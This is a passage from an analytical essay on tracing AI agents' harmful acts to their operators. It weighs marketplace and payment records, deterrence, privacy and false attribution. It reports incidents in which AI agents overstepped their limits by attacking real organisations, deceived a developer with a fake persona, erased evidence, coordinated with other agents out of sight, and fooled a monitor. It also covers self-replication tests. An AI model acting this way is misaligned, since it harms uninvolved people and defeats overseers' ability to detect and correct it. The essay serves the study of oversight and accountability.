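The payment is a less certain source of evidence, because clients don't always pay. Lavrynovych got nothing for burning the car, since his companion had filmed only two seconds of the fire before running away. Wagner apparently refused to pay the full fee for the Leyton warehouse. On RentAHuman, one of the researchers applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, completed it and sent a screenshot with the application. The client never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 tasks that Mehta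 and Deshkumar found marked as completed, 35 had no worker officially assigned. A client who gets the work done at the application stage may leave no payment to trace.

When handlers do pay, they often use cryptocurrency. El Money offered £3,000 in it, CFJC Today reported. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, as covered in Fosse 107's *How Russia is using disposable agents from Ukraine to sabotage Europe*, describes the recruits as part of a "gig economy" of sabotage. They are promised cryptocurrency, which makes the source of the money hard to trace.

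In one respect, the parcel case should be easier to trace than these. Earl's handlers used an app with encrypted chats, where either side could delete messages from both phones. A freelance marketplace is a company with an office and a database, and it keeps its own record of the errand even if the client or the freelancer deletes theirs. This advantage disappears if an agent recruits on a messaging app instead, as El Money did, and nothing prevents an agent from doing so.

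### What marketplaces and payment firms would have to do

The sabotage cases suggest that the trail of evidence is strong up to the client's account and weak beyond it. So most of the duties that would help investigators concern what a marketplace knows about its clients.

A marketplace could be required to check the identity of anyone who posts a task. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* already requires clients and workers to give complete and accurate information, including whatever Amazon needs to verify their identity. Checking the account's owner would also work when the agent has no ID of its own, because the marketplace would be identifying the operator rather than the AI.

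Identity checks also exclude honest people. When a JURIST writer tried to register as a worker from Iran, RentAHuman replied that tasks were not available there. The writer argues that automated compliance checks tend to block far more people than the law requires. Similar checks on clients could shut out small businesses and people without a bank account that the software recognises, while someone with a borrowed or stolen identity might still get through.

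Payment records would complement identity checks. A marketplace that holds money in escrow receives it from a card, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet, and could keep those details with each task. If the name on the marketplace account differed from the name on the card, police could question both people. Unlike the provider's log, this record needn't contain any of the operator's conversations with the AI, so keeping it for several years would be less intrusive.

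Mehta and Deshkumar would also require marketplaces to label agents accurately and to show workers whether a task came through the web page, an API key or the Model Context Protocol. Showing how a task arrived is easy because the server already has that information and doesn't need to trust the client. The freelancer would learn that a program had posted her errand, but not whether an AI had thought of it. They also want marketplaces to warn workers about risky types of tasks and to stop clients from withdrawing the money once people have applied, which would incidentally preserve a payment to trace.

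A warning might lead the freelancer to ask what was in the parcel. The marketplace could also be required to ask the client that question before publishing a task that appears to make no sense. The study's closest proposal is to require human approval for tasks above a certain level of risk, based on the number of workers, the price and the category. A $25 delivery by one person would not be flagged for its price or number of workers, so the rule would have to include deliveries to strangers' buildings as a category.

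This would be practical on a small site. YeckehZaare's snapshot of RentAHuman contained fewer than 400 tasks that involved doing something in the physical world, and one employee could read them all. On a marketplace with thousands of deliveries a day, one employee could read very few, and most of the odd ones would turn out to be harmless, such as birthday surprises.

Reading tasks one at a time also misses the pattern between them. In an example from JURIST, someone asks an agent to find out a person's daily routine. The agent hires one worker to note when the person leaves a building, another to photograph an address and a third to record which car is parked outside a house. None of the workers could recognise this as stalking, but the marketplace could if the same client account had posted all three tasks and a person or a program compared them.

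### The parcel, starting from the freelancer

In the parcel case, the freelancer and her phone lead police to the marketplace and the client account. The marketplace can also give them the prefix showing that a program made the posting. It can identify the source of the $25 too, and what happens next depends mostly on that source.

| How the client paid | What the police learn | Where the trail may stop |
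| --- | --- | --- |
| Card or bank transfer | The account holder's name | At a stolen card or a borrowed account |
| Cryptocurrency bought from a company that checks identity | The buyer's name, if that company answers | At a company abroad that ignores the request |
| Cryptocurrency from an unknown wallet | The wallet's address and its other payments | At the wallet |
| No payment | Nothing | At the client account |

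If the payment leads to a named operator, the police can look for the AI by searching the operator's computer for the agent's software and the operator's bank statements for payments to an AI provider. Once they know the provider and the account, they can ask for that account's sessions on the day of the posting, instead of trying to match a nineteen-word message against every session the provider hosted. If the model was self-hosted, the only log may be on the computer the police already have.

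The same method works when an AI persuades someone without hiring them, and the chain is often shorter, with no marketplace or payment to trace. People usually talk to chatbots through their own accounts, so the person's phone would show which company to ask.

The payment shows whose money the agent spent, but finding the operator doesn't establish whose idea the break-in was. The payment is enough for Ayres and Balkin's standard of reasonable care, but not for a prosecution that has to prove intent.

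If the money came from an unknown wallet, the police might get no further than investigators did with El Money. They would have a display name, a wallet address and a prefix showing that a program had posted the errand. The prefix records how the program connected to the marketplace but not which model it used, so the police still wouldn't know which provider to ask.

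## The case against relying on tracing

Some sceptics object even to traces that succeed. Suppose the police in the parcel case did learn which provider to ask, and traced the session to an operator. They might have the wrong operator, it might be too late to prevent anything, and the search might have exposed the conversations of people who had nothing to do with the parcel.

### An AI may have nothing to fear

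People who expect the police to find them are less likely to commit a crime. *Law Informs Code* (2022) quotes the legal scholars Lemley and Casey, who point out that courts can rely on this because most people don't want to go to jail. They argue that a robot will respond to a sanction only if its algorithms count it when weighing risks against rewards.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) focus on AI systems that are about as capable as people and pursue long-term goals humans don't share. In an article for Lawfare, they argue that such an AI would expect people to turn it off whether or not it had harmed anyone, so the threat of punishment would give it no extra reason to avoid causing harm.

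A little arithmetic makes the point clearer. Let *L* be what the AI loses if people turn it off. Let *p*₀ be the chance of this if it behaves, and *p*₁ the chance if it commits the crime. The threat deters it only by the difference:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L*

Better tracing raises *p*₁, the chance of being punished after doing wrong, but deterrence also depends on *p*₀, the chance of suffering the same penalty anyway. An innocent person has almost no chance of going to prison, so if tracing raises *p*₁ to 0.9, the threat of prison keeps about 90% of its force. But if an AI puts *p*₀ at 0.95, even perfect tracing leaves the threat with only 5% of its force. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) An instance that exists for a single errand has even less to lose, since it will have stopped running before anyone investigates.

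Tracing can still deter the operator, who is a person with money and freedom to lose, but this only prevents crimes the operator could have stopped. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares AI agents to employees and company directors, whose aims differ from those of the people they work for. Closer supervision reduces the risk but removes much of the benefit of delegating. If an operator asks an agent for a report on a rival's prices, leaves it unsupervised, and it commits a crime, the operator may be easy to punish, but the threat of punishment would have had little effect on what the agent did.

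In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law can deter AIs, because a competent agent will avoid a harmful act if the penalty would set back its goals more than the act would advance them. Deterrence requires the law to tell AIs apart, since penalizing the wrong AI doesn't deter the one responsible. On this view, tracing is necessary for deterring AIs but not sufficient.

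They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which identifiable people would own and AIs would run. The A-corp would hold the money and computing power its AIs need, and the law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. If the A-corp had to pay damages, its AIs would have less to spend on their goals, so the AIs in charge would have a reason to supervise the others.

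The proposal is untested, and it gives an AI a reason to behave only if the AI depends on the company's resources. An agent with another source of money could hire the freelancer without using a certificate. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists other possible sanctions, including disabling an agent, cancelling its registration and confiscating its assets, but warns that they would be hard to design. It also discusses agents that would obey the law without any threat because they treat it as binding in itself.

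### When a trace comes too late

Some acts can't be undone, and identifying the AI responsible for them won't help the victims. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control of an AI would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A plan for responding is useful only when control can be regained. He adds that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions.

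He would therefore invest in measures that work even when nobody knows which AI is responsible. These include switches that let people physically shut down power supplies, and hardware that stops autonomous machines from acting without authorisation. He expects such measures to deter a hostile AI too, by making it less sure that a takeover would succeed, and this may work even if the AI doesn't fear punishment.

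Supporters of tracing can reply that most harmful acts are neither final nor isolated. The freelancer's parcel might be the first of ten errands. If police traced it to its client account, the marketplace could withdraw the other nine and warn the people who had accepted them. The arrests after the Leyton warehouse fire similarly prevented further attacks.

Chan and colleagues describe how IDs could help stop an agent that nobody wants to punish. In their scenario, a user's agent visits many websites to recommend films and products, but it malfunctions and starts to spam discussion forums and overload other services. Any one website can block the agent, but it can move on to the next. If every service reports the same ID to the provider, the provider can see that one agent is behind all the complaints and shut it down. This works only if the provider reads the reports and acts on them.

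Tracing also works less well against an AI that is trying to survive. Gruetzemacher warns that such a system might leave dormant copies on other devices and restart once people relax their restrictions. Investigators would then need to find the copies as well as the instance that hired the freelancer.

### Choosing a response before knowing the culprit

Exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, give a better idea of why governments might want attribution during a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same two-hour scenario, with 50 participants in all, including 17 current or former government officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The participants played senior members of the US National Security Council, and at first nobody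 told them who was behind the attack.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent China from acting elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If AI agents had acted on their own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare for a confrontation with China while asking for its close cooperation, so they wanted a quick way to trace an agent to its origin or owner. They also wanted to know whether the attack was an accident.

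The exercises show that people in this position would want attribution, but not that they could get it in time. The organisers supplied it after a fictional week, when the agents had already spread around the world and were taking over factories. Many participants thought an effective response might be almost impossible by then. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem.

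The participants also listed steps worth taking regardless of who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A sceptic could reasonably argue that governments should pay for these first. However, these measures would do little about a $25 errand, since a delivery to a reception desk doesn't involve breaking into a computer.

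### The risk to everyone else's privacy

Another objection is that tracing could enable surveillance if it works very well. A system that can link any message to its author will hold information about many innocent people, and others will want to use that information.

Chan and colleagues raise much of this objection themselves. An identifier alone doesn't reveal who an agent's user is, but the times and details of the agent's activities might. Once IDs exist, there will be pressure to attach more information to them, for instance because a pattern of activity seems to predict fraud. If a provider keeps a database linking IDs to accounts, hackers might steal it, or a government might demand the names of users it dislikes.

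They also worry that services will use IDs to rank people. A marketplace might find that users with some characteristic commit more fraud and refuse them all, even though something else causes the fraud. They compare this to abusive-language detection software that is biased against African American English. They add that refusing people because of a characteristic may be unjust even when its link to fraud is real.

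Businesses could also use an ID to follow an agent from one service to another, much as cookies track people across websites. Tracking an agent that handles its user's shopping, travel and messages for a year would reveal a lot about that person. Advertisers and political campaigns might then try to influence the agent's recommendations. If most services came to prefer agents with IDs, people who objected to this might have no practical way to opt out.

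Certifying an agent as safe can intrude more on its user's privacy than giving it an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could check an agent's history for prompt injections and add a certificate to its ID. The third party would have to see the whole history, which for a personal assistant might include details of the user's illnesses and relationships. As an alternative, Chan and colleagues suggest testing the agent's behaviour, which would avoid reading the history but might miss an injected instruction.

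### Twenty million conversations

Others can obtain stored conversations for a purpose the users never expected. In November 2025 Ona Wang, a US magistrate judge, ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the New York Times and other news organisations that were suing it for copyright infringement.

In its objection, OpenAI (2025) said the news organisations had conceded that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with their claims, which leaves fewer than 2,000 that might. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, Wang considered the logs relevant both to whether OpenAI had infringed copyright and to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence.

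District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The law firm Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* explains that he found three safeguards sufficient. The plaintiffs would get 20 million conversations rather than billions, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order would limit who could see them. He also thought users had a weaker privacy interest in these conversations than people have in secretly recorded phone calls, because the users had chosen to share their conversations with OpenAI.

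The news organisations were not trying to identify anyone, so the order is not an example of tracing. A request to trace a message would in one way be more intrusive, because its purpose is to find a person and so names could not be removed. But it could also be much narrower. If the police have already identified a suspect's account, they need only its conversations from one day.

Prosecutors already use people's chat logs as evidence against them. When US authorities charged a man with starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, they cited his ChatGPT history, including a question about fault for a fire caused by cigarettes (Malkin, 2026, *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence*). Conversations with a chatbot don't have the legal protection that conversations with a lawyer or therapist do, and Malkin suspects that few users know this.

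Some critics would prefer companies to keep fewer records. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data, and shouldn't keep it longer than it needs to. This conflicts with the police's interest in longer retention. A provider that follows Kriger's advice will have no records to hand over to a newspaper's lawyers, but also none to help trace the parcel errand.

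### Ways to limit the exposure

Selective disclosure would let each party see only the part of an ID that it needs, and only government authorities would see the user's name. Software could also answer questions about private data without revealing it. For example, a marketplace could learn whether an agent's instructions contain text designed to defeat its safety rules, without reading the instructions. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to stop someone who has a user's name from passing it on.

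A provider could also search its own logs and release only the matches, as in the canary protocol. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed something like this in the copyright case, offering to search the 20 million conversations itself and produce the results, but Wang rejected the proposal. OpenAI was the defendant, so the search would have let it select the evidence against itself. The same conflict of interest could arise in the parcel case if the building's owner sued the provider because its model had planned the break-in. A court could appoint an independent examiner to run the search on the provider's computers, which would keep unrelated conversations there without relying on the provider's word.

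Limits on who may make requests, like those in the canary protocol, are important for both searches and registries of pseudonymous identifiers. But restricting requests to authorised bodies protects people only as well as the law that authorises them. In a country that imprisons its critics, the police are authorised too, and they could use a system built to trace who arranged a parcel errand to find who wrote a leaflet criticising the government.

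Lawmakers could reduce the risk by requiring IDs only for agents run by companies and public bodies, not for personal assistants. This would protect most private conversations, but it would also exempt the operator in the parcel case if he had set up the agent at home.

### When the trail leads to the wrong person

*How to Count AIs* opens with an imagined case from 2030. A user accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up a slow internet connection, and the assistant enlists a swarm of other AI agents. Three months later, two FBI agents tell the user that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. An AI that called itself a particular version of Claude had authorised the connection, but nobody admits to running it, and some of the other AI agents no longer exist.

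The user in this story tapped "Yes", and the connection came from the user's home, so investigators would have accurate records pointing to someone who knew almost nothing about what happened. A borrowed or forged ID is worse because it can point to someone with no connection to the events, as the caller ID on the fake Biden calls did.

A mistake is harder to correct when courts trust the system that made it. Britain's Post Office prosecuted people who ran its local branches for cash shortfalls that were actually errors in its Horizon accounting software. English courts presumed a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the accused had little access to the software. Courts across the UK convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases that relied on Horizon.

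An operator accused because of an agent ID could face a similar problem. The provider, which would have issued the ID and would hold the log, would know far more than the operator about how either could fail. Malkin reports concern among legal scholars that coding errors, opaque systems and the people using them can make AI-related evidence unreliable. She also doubts whether American trials, which depend on each side challenging the other's evidence, are well equipped to deal with such evidence.

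The danger is even greater when a government is choosing a military response. If the participants in RAND's exercises had blamed China for the AI agents' actions, they would have threatened the country whose help they most needed.

### What counts as independent support

The usual reply is to treat an ID as a lead that needs independent support. Chan and colleagues also want everyone who can see an ID to learn when someone has compromised it. This is sensible, but several matching records can all contain the same mistake. If a thief has taken over an operator's accounts, the agent ID, the provider's log and the marketplace's records will all point to the victim.

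| What went wrong | Records that may repeat the mistake | Records that may reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A thief used the operator's login | Agent ID, provider's account record, marketplace account | The device and location of the login; the operator's own computer |
| Someone attached a genuine ID to a different agent | The marketplace's copy of the ID | The provider's log, if the ID's session never produced the errand |
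| An attacker hijacked the agent with a prompt injection | Agent ID, account, payment | The session, including the web page or email that the agent read |
| A registry recorded the wrong owner | Every record that took the name from the registry | The source of the payment, if the payment firm checked identity itself |

A second record adds little unless it could have been right when the first was wrong. In the parcel case, a match between the ID and the marketplace account would add little if one login controlled both. Finding the agent's software and the plan on the operator's own computer would add much more.

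Most records that could clear an innocent operator are private, such as the full session and login history. A provider that deletes them quickly protects its users from surveillance, but may leave a wrongly accused user with no defence. One compromise is for the provider to delete logs quickly by default, but let anyone named in an investigation ask it to preserve their logs and give their lawyer access. This would help only people who heard about the investigation before the provider deleted their logs.

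### What evidence would answer each objection

The surveillance objection accepts that tracing works but holds that it intrudes too much on privacy. This objection gets stronger as tracing improves, so better technology for matching messages to sessions can't answer it. Providers and registries could answer it by publishing how many requests they receive from authorities, which authorities make them, and how many unrelated conversations someone reads for each operator identified.

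The false-accusation objection is that tracing does not work reliably. Testing could answer it if the organisers knew who had run each agent and included cases with stolen logins and copied IDs. The canary tests measured only whether a provider could find a marked session, so they don't show whether an investigator would then name the right person.

The deterrence objection is also that tracing doesn't work, but here the reason is that it wouldn't deter AIs even if investigators found the right one every time. Researchers could test part of this by telling some agents that their actions are traceable and comparing how often they break rules with how often other agents do. Even if it made no difference, tracing could still be worthwhile if it were fast enough to stop an AI partway through a plan. In the parcel case, the break-in came two days after the delivery, so a trace that started on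 the afternoon of the delivery and took a day might have prevented it.

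## Would the records exist, and could they be trusted, if the AI worked against its overseers?

A trace can finish in a day only if the records still exist and nobody has falsified them. The operator has the most obvious reason to tamper with them, but a capable AI trying to stay hidden might do so too, and it would have written many of them itself.

Where an AI agent runs mostly determines how many records it could affect. A hosted agent sends its calls to a company that logs them under a customer's account. An in-house agent runs inside the systems of the company that developed its model, usually during training or testing, and has no outside customer. An unwatched agent runs on hardware where no provider sees its calls, such as its operator's own computer.

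| Agent | Records of what the AI wrote | Who has to be honest | Records that other people hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted | The provider's log, and perhaps the operator's | The provider | The freelancer's phone, the marketplace's database, the payment firm's records |
| In-house | The developer's transcripts and security logs | The developer, which is both provider and operator | The freelancer's phone, the marketplace's database, the payment firm's records, the logs of any company the agent attacked |
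| Unwatched | Whatever the agent's own software saves | The operator, or nobody if the AI controls the machine | The freelancer's phone, the marketplace's database, the payment firm's records, the customer records of any company that rented out the hardware |

The best-documented incidents of 2026 involved hosted and in-house agents. These incidents were easy cases because they happened during testing and the organisations that ran the agents wanted to find out what had gone wrong. They still show which records existed, who connected each act to the agent and how long that took.

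### An AI that needed someone's approval

In the case closest to the parcel errand, an AI tried to get a stranger to do something it couldn't do itself. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, set seven models a security challenge on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, each requiring an agent to find a protected piece of data. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

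In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

The most serious case involved GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent wrongly believed that it could take over its target by infecting myNetwork, a real program on the site with no connection to the test. Anyone can propose a change to such a program, but the change takes effect only if the program's maintainer accepts it. The agent proposed a change containing hidden malware and then tried to get the maintainer to accept it.

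The maintainer, much like the freelancer, was therefore someone an AI needed for a single act. There was no payment, so the agent relied on persuasion.

### What the people on GitHub could see

The maintainer saw a proposed change from an account called miraholt31. The maintainer also received emails, some with malicious downloads attached, from people who didn't exist. If the maintainer had called the police, the evidence would have been an account name, some email addresses and the text of the messages.

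Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, came across the proposed change, noticed the malware and posted a public warning. Miraholt31 denied it, and a second account, in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, said the change was harmless. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly (NDTV, *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*). He checked again and stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change for security reasons.

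Demir thought he was arguing with a human hacker, partly because he didn't expect an AI to lie to developers. He learned it was an AI only when AISI contacted him. Nothing he or the maintainer had seen showed that an AI was involved, let alone which one, or that the two accounts were connected.

Demir, the student who exposed the malware, also used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check the code. A search of Anthropic's logs for the malware might therefore have returned Demir's session.

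### What AISI's logs added

AISI had a transcript of what the agent read, wrote and did in every run. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that the 122 runs together contained more than 212,000 messages. The transcripts showed that one agent had written the comments from both accounts.

They also contained the agent's written reasoning. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that sets the public comments beside a summary of that reasoning. The agent planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes after its own reply, "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". It then thanked the second account for its independent verification. On GitHub this looked like two programmers agreeing, and it would probably have looked the same to a police officer reading the page later.

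The transcripts also showed which instance of the agent wrote a particular message, which GitHub's records might not have shown. AISI found that one agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found these and used them. Identifying the person or company behind one of those accounts would therefore not have shown an investigator which instance wrote a given message.

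### Why the trace was so easy

The trace began on the morning of 28 July, when AISI's own security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, which hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious proposal. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The agents had been acting against real targets since 25 July, so discovery took at most about three days.

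AISI could work this quickly because it was the operator. It knew which agents were running and had only 122 transcripts to read, while a commercial provider might have to search millions of sessions. It didn't need a warrant, and none of the records had passed their deletion date. AISI also wanted to know the answer and was willing to publish it.

A trace starting with the maintainer would have been much harder, though nobody had to attempt one. GitHub could have supplied the accounts' connection records, but the anonymity network might have made them useless. Without AISI's cooperation, the maintainer and Demir would probably still believe a human hacker was responsible.

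Even AISI was somewhat lucky to catch the activity, which it found through general security monitoring because it had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. It later searched about 40,000 older transcripts for cases it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### The evidence the agent changed

METR's June catalogue of incidents included no agent that had taken effective steps to erase evidence from its logs. In the GitHub incident a month later, the agent did try to remove evidence, though from a public page. The Record reported that after Demir's warning, the agent rewrote its code history to remove the malware and claimed it had included the code by accident.

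This failed because others had records that the agent couldn't change. Demir had already seen the malware and described it publicly, and AISI had the transcript. AISI says that none of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's systems. The incident therefore shows that an agent may alter the records it controls, but not what would happen if an agent attacked the log itself.

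Two analyses published on 23 October are evidence against the explanation that the agent was simply confused. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports AISI's finding that Mythos 5 often continued the attack despite repeated information that its targets were real people with no part in the test. Anthropic restarted the run many times from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

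The conditions were unusual, however. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, explains that faulty instructions had told the agent that the intended solution was off limits, which left it with almost no permitted way to succeed. The agent deceived people to finish its task. An AI trying to escape its overseers might put more effort into making the logs misleading.

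The replays also required both the transcript and the model. If an unwatched agent had carried out the same attack, nobody outside could have tested how likely it was to behave this way.

### A week between two investigations

When agents run inside the company that developed them, the provider has no separate operator to report on. The attack on Hugging Face shows how much then depends on that company.

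Hugging Face had a detailed record of what the attackers did. Its timeline, which Dubach summarises, covers 17,613 actions, starting at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and ending on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off access. The attackers reached the company's main systems on 11 July. But when the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it said it didn't know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had also reported the attack to law enforcement without being able to name a suspect, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

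OpenAI explained how the two companies made the connection in a technical report published in August. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert that seemed unrelated led OpenAI's staff to one of their own tests of hacking ability. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had been using.

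Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. During its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. That day, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that the two companies were probably looking at the same incident. It announced this publicly on 21 July.

These clues were things the agents had used or left behind, and nobody had designed them to identify an agent. They became useful only when two organisations compared their evidence. Since one of the clues was the name of an OpenAI server, Hugging Face might eventually have traced the agents to OpenAI without help. But its own evidence could not have shown which test the agents were running or what OpenAI had asked them to do.

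### Records that people had already read

OpenAI's records had contained warnings for weeks. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on a server meant only for distributing software, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the test that later led to the attack. The staff who investigated linked the activity to that test and to the improvised message board, but the people on call advised against stopping the run, saying it wasn't necessary.

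On 5 July OpenAI discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the server. It took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

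The records existed, and people had read some of them before any agent entered Hugging Face's systems. Better logging alone would not have helped much, because the people who saw the message board didn't realise how serious it was, and those in charge of incident response didn't know enough about it. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

Another problem was that OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for the software server, so a record showing that credential couldn't establish which agent had used it. Agents also gained administrator rights on the server, and responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. Such rights can include the power to change records stored on the server. An investigator would want to check those records against copies kept somewhere the agents had not reached, such as Hugging Face's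 own timeline.

The agents' messages to each other were valuable evidence. METR reviewed the incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Outside reviewers can correct a company's account of itself, but these reviewers depended on OpenAI for their material.

### Incidents hidden in a large log

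Anthropic's incidents took longer to emerge, although the company had the transcripts all along. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent. The search missed a group of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident that had happened in January, at least six months earlier.

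Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first selected the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Searching for a kind of behaviour, as here, is harder than searching for a particular code or sentence, and the search relied on one Claude model to recognise what another had done.

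That reliance can fail even when nobody has changed the log. Anthropic tested new monitoring software on the transcripts and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was happening in a simulation. An agent's written reasoning may also not reveal its purpose. Anthropic later regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

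Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in these four incidents. It has signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with METR. The investigation will initially last eight weeks. The agreement is a reasonable answer to the worry that a developer may describe its own agents too favorably, but a developer that wanted to hide an incident would not have to sign one.

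The Australian government learned only on 10 September that an AI agent had gained access on 18 June to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

| Incident | When the agent acted | When people outside knew of the link | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's test on GitHub | 25–28 July | By 4 August | At most 7 days after the last act |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7 days after the attack ended |
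| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | 84 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | By 30 July | At most about 4 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | By 9 September | At most about 8 months |

Staff discovered incidents fastest when a security alert prompted them to look at agents that were still running. Searches of old transcripts took months to uncover incidents. If a provider deleted its logs after 30 days, the police could expect to find the session in the first two cases but might find nothing in the others.

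These incidents also make tracing look easier than it is, because the table includes only those that somebody found. Nobody knows how many cases remain undiscovered in the same companies' logs or happened where there was no log.

### Hardware that no provider watches

If no one was monitoring the agent, the police would have to rely on the people and companies it dealt with, and on any computer they could find.

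This could happen most simply if someone ran an open-weight model, one that its developer lets anyone download. How much this matters depends on how far such models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the average gap at about three months in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (October 2025). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put it at four to eight months.

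If a gap of three to eight months still holds, an open-weight model with roughly the abilities Mythos 5 showed in July 2026 would appear between October 2026 and March 2027. This is only a rough guide, because the estimates compare models on general tests, and models with similar scores can differ widely in how well they deceive people or carry on with a long task. The replays of the GitHub incident also suggest that ability alone doesn't determine whether a model attempts such an attack.

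Hardware limits who can run these models privately. The largest ones need several expensive chips, which most people would have to rent. A company that rents out bare machines may not see what a model writes, but it has records of the customer's account, the payment and when the machine was running. Smaller models may leave none of these records, because someone running one at home needs no hosting company. Epoch AI found in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025) that a single high-end gaming card could run models about as good as the best available 6 to 12 months earlier.

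In these cases, the police can at least question the operator who downloaded the model and set it running, even if that person has deleted the agent's saved messages.

### What tests of self-replication show

The hardest case would be an AI that copied itself to other machines and kept running without an operator. No account holder would have knowingly started the copy, and the copy might control the records on its machine.

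*RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI, tests parts of this ability with 86 tasks in areas such as obtaining a model's files, getting computing power, earning money and staying in operation. With ten attempts at each task, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but on only nine of the 20 for the hardest version of each task. Models had particular trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

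Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its trends report. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues told two open-weight models to copy themselves. One succeeded in half of its trials and the other in nine-tenths. However, the researchers had already put the model's files on the machine and supplied software for running commands, and they counted a trial as a success if a second copy started on the same machine.

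These tests show that models can carry out many of the steps, but not that a copy could survive on the real internet while people tried to shut it down. Success on separate steps can also give a misleading impression of the whole. If an AI had to complete four steps in a row and had a 60% chance at each, it would get through all four about 13% of the time:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

An AI that could retry after each failure would do better than this. The tests also measure what a model can do when asked, so they don't show that a model would try to copy itself without being asked.

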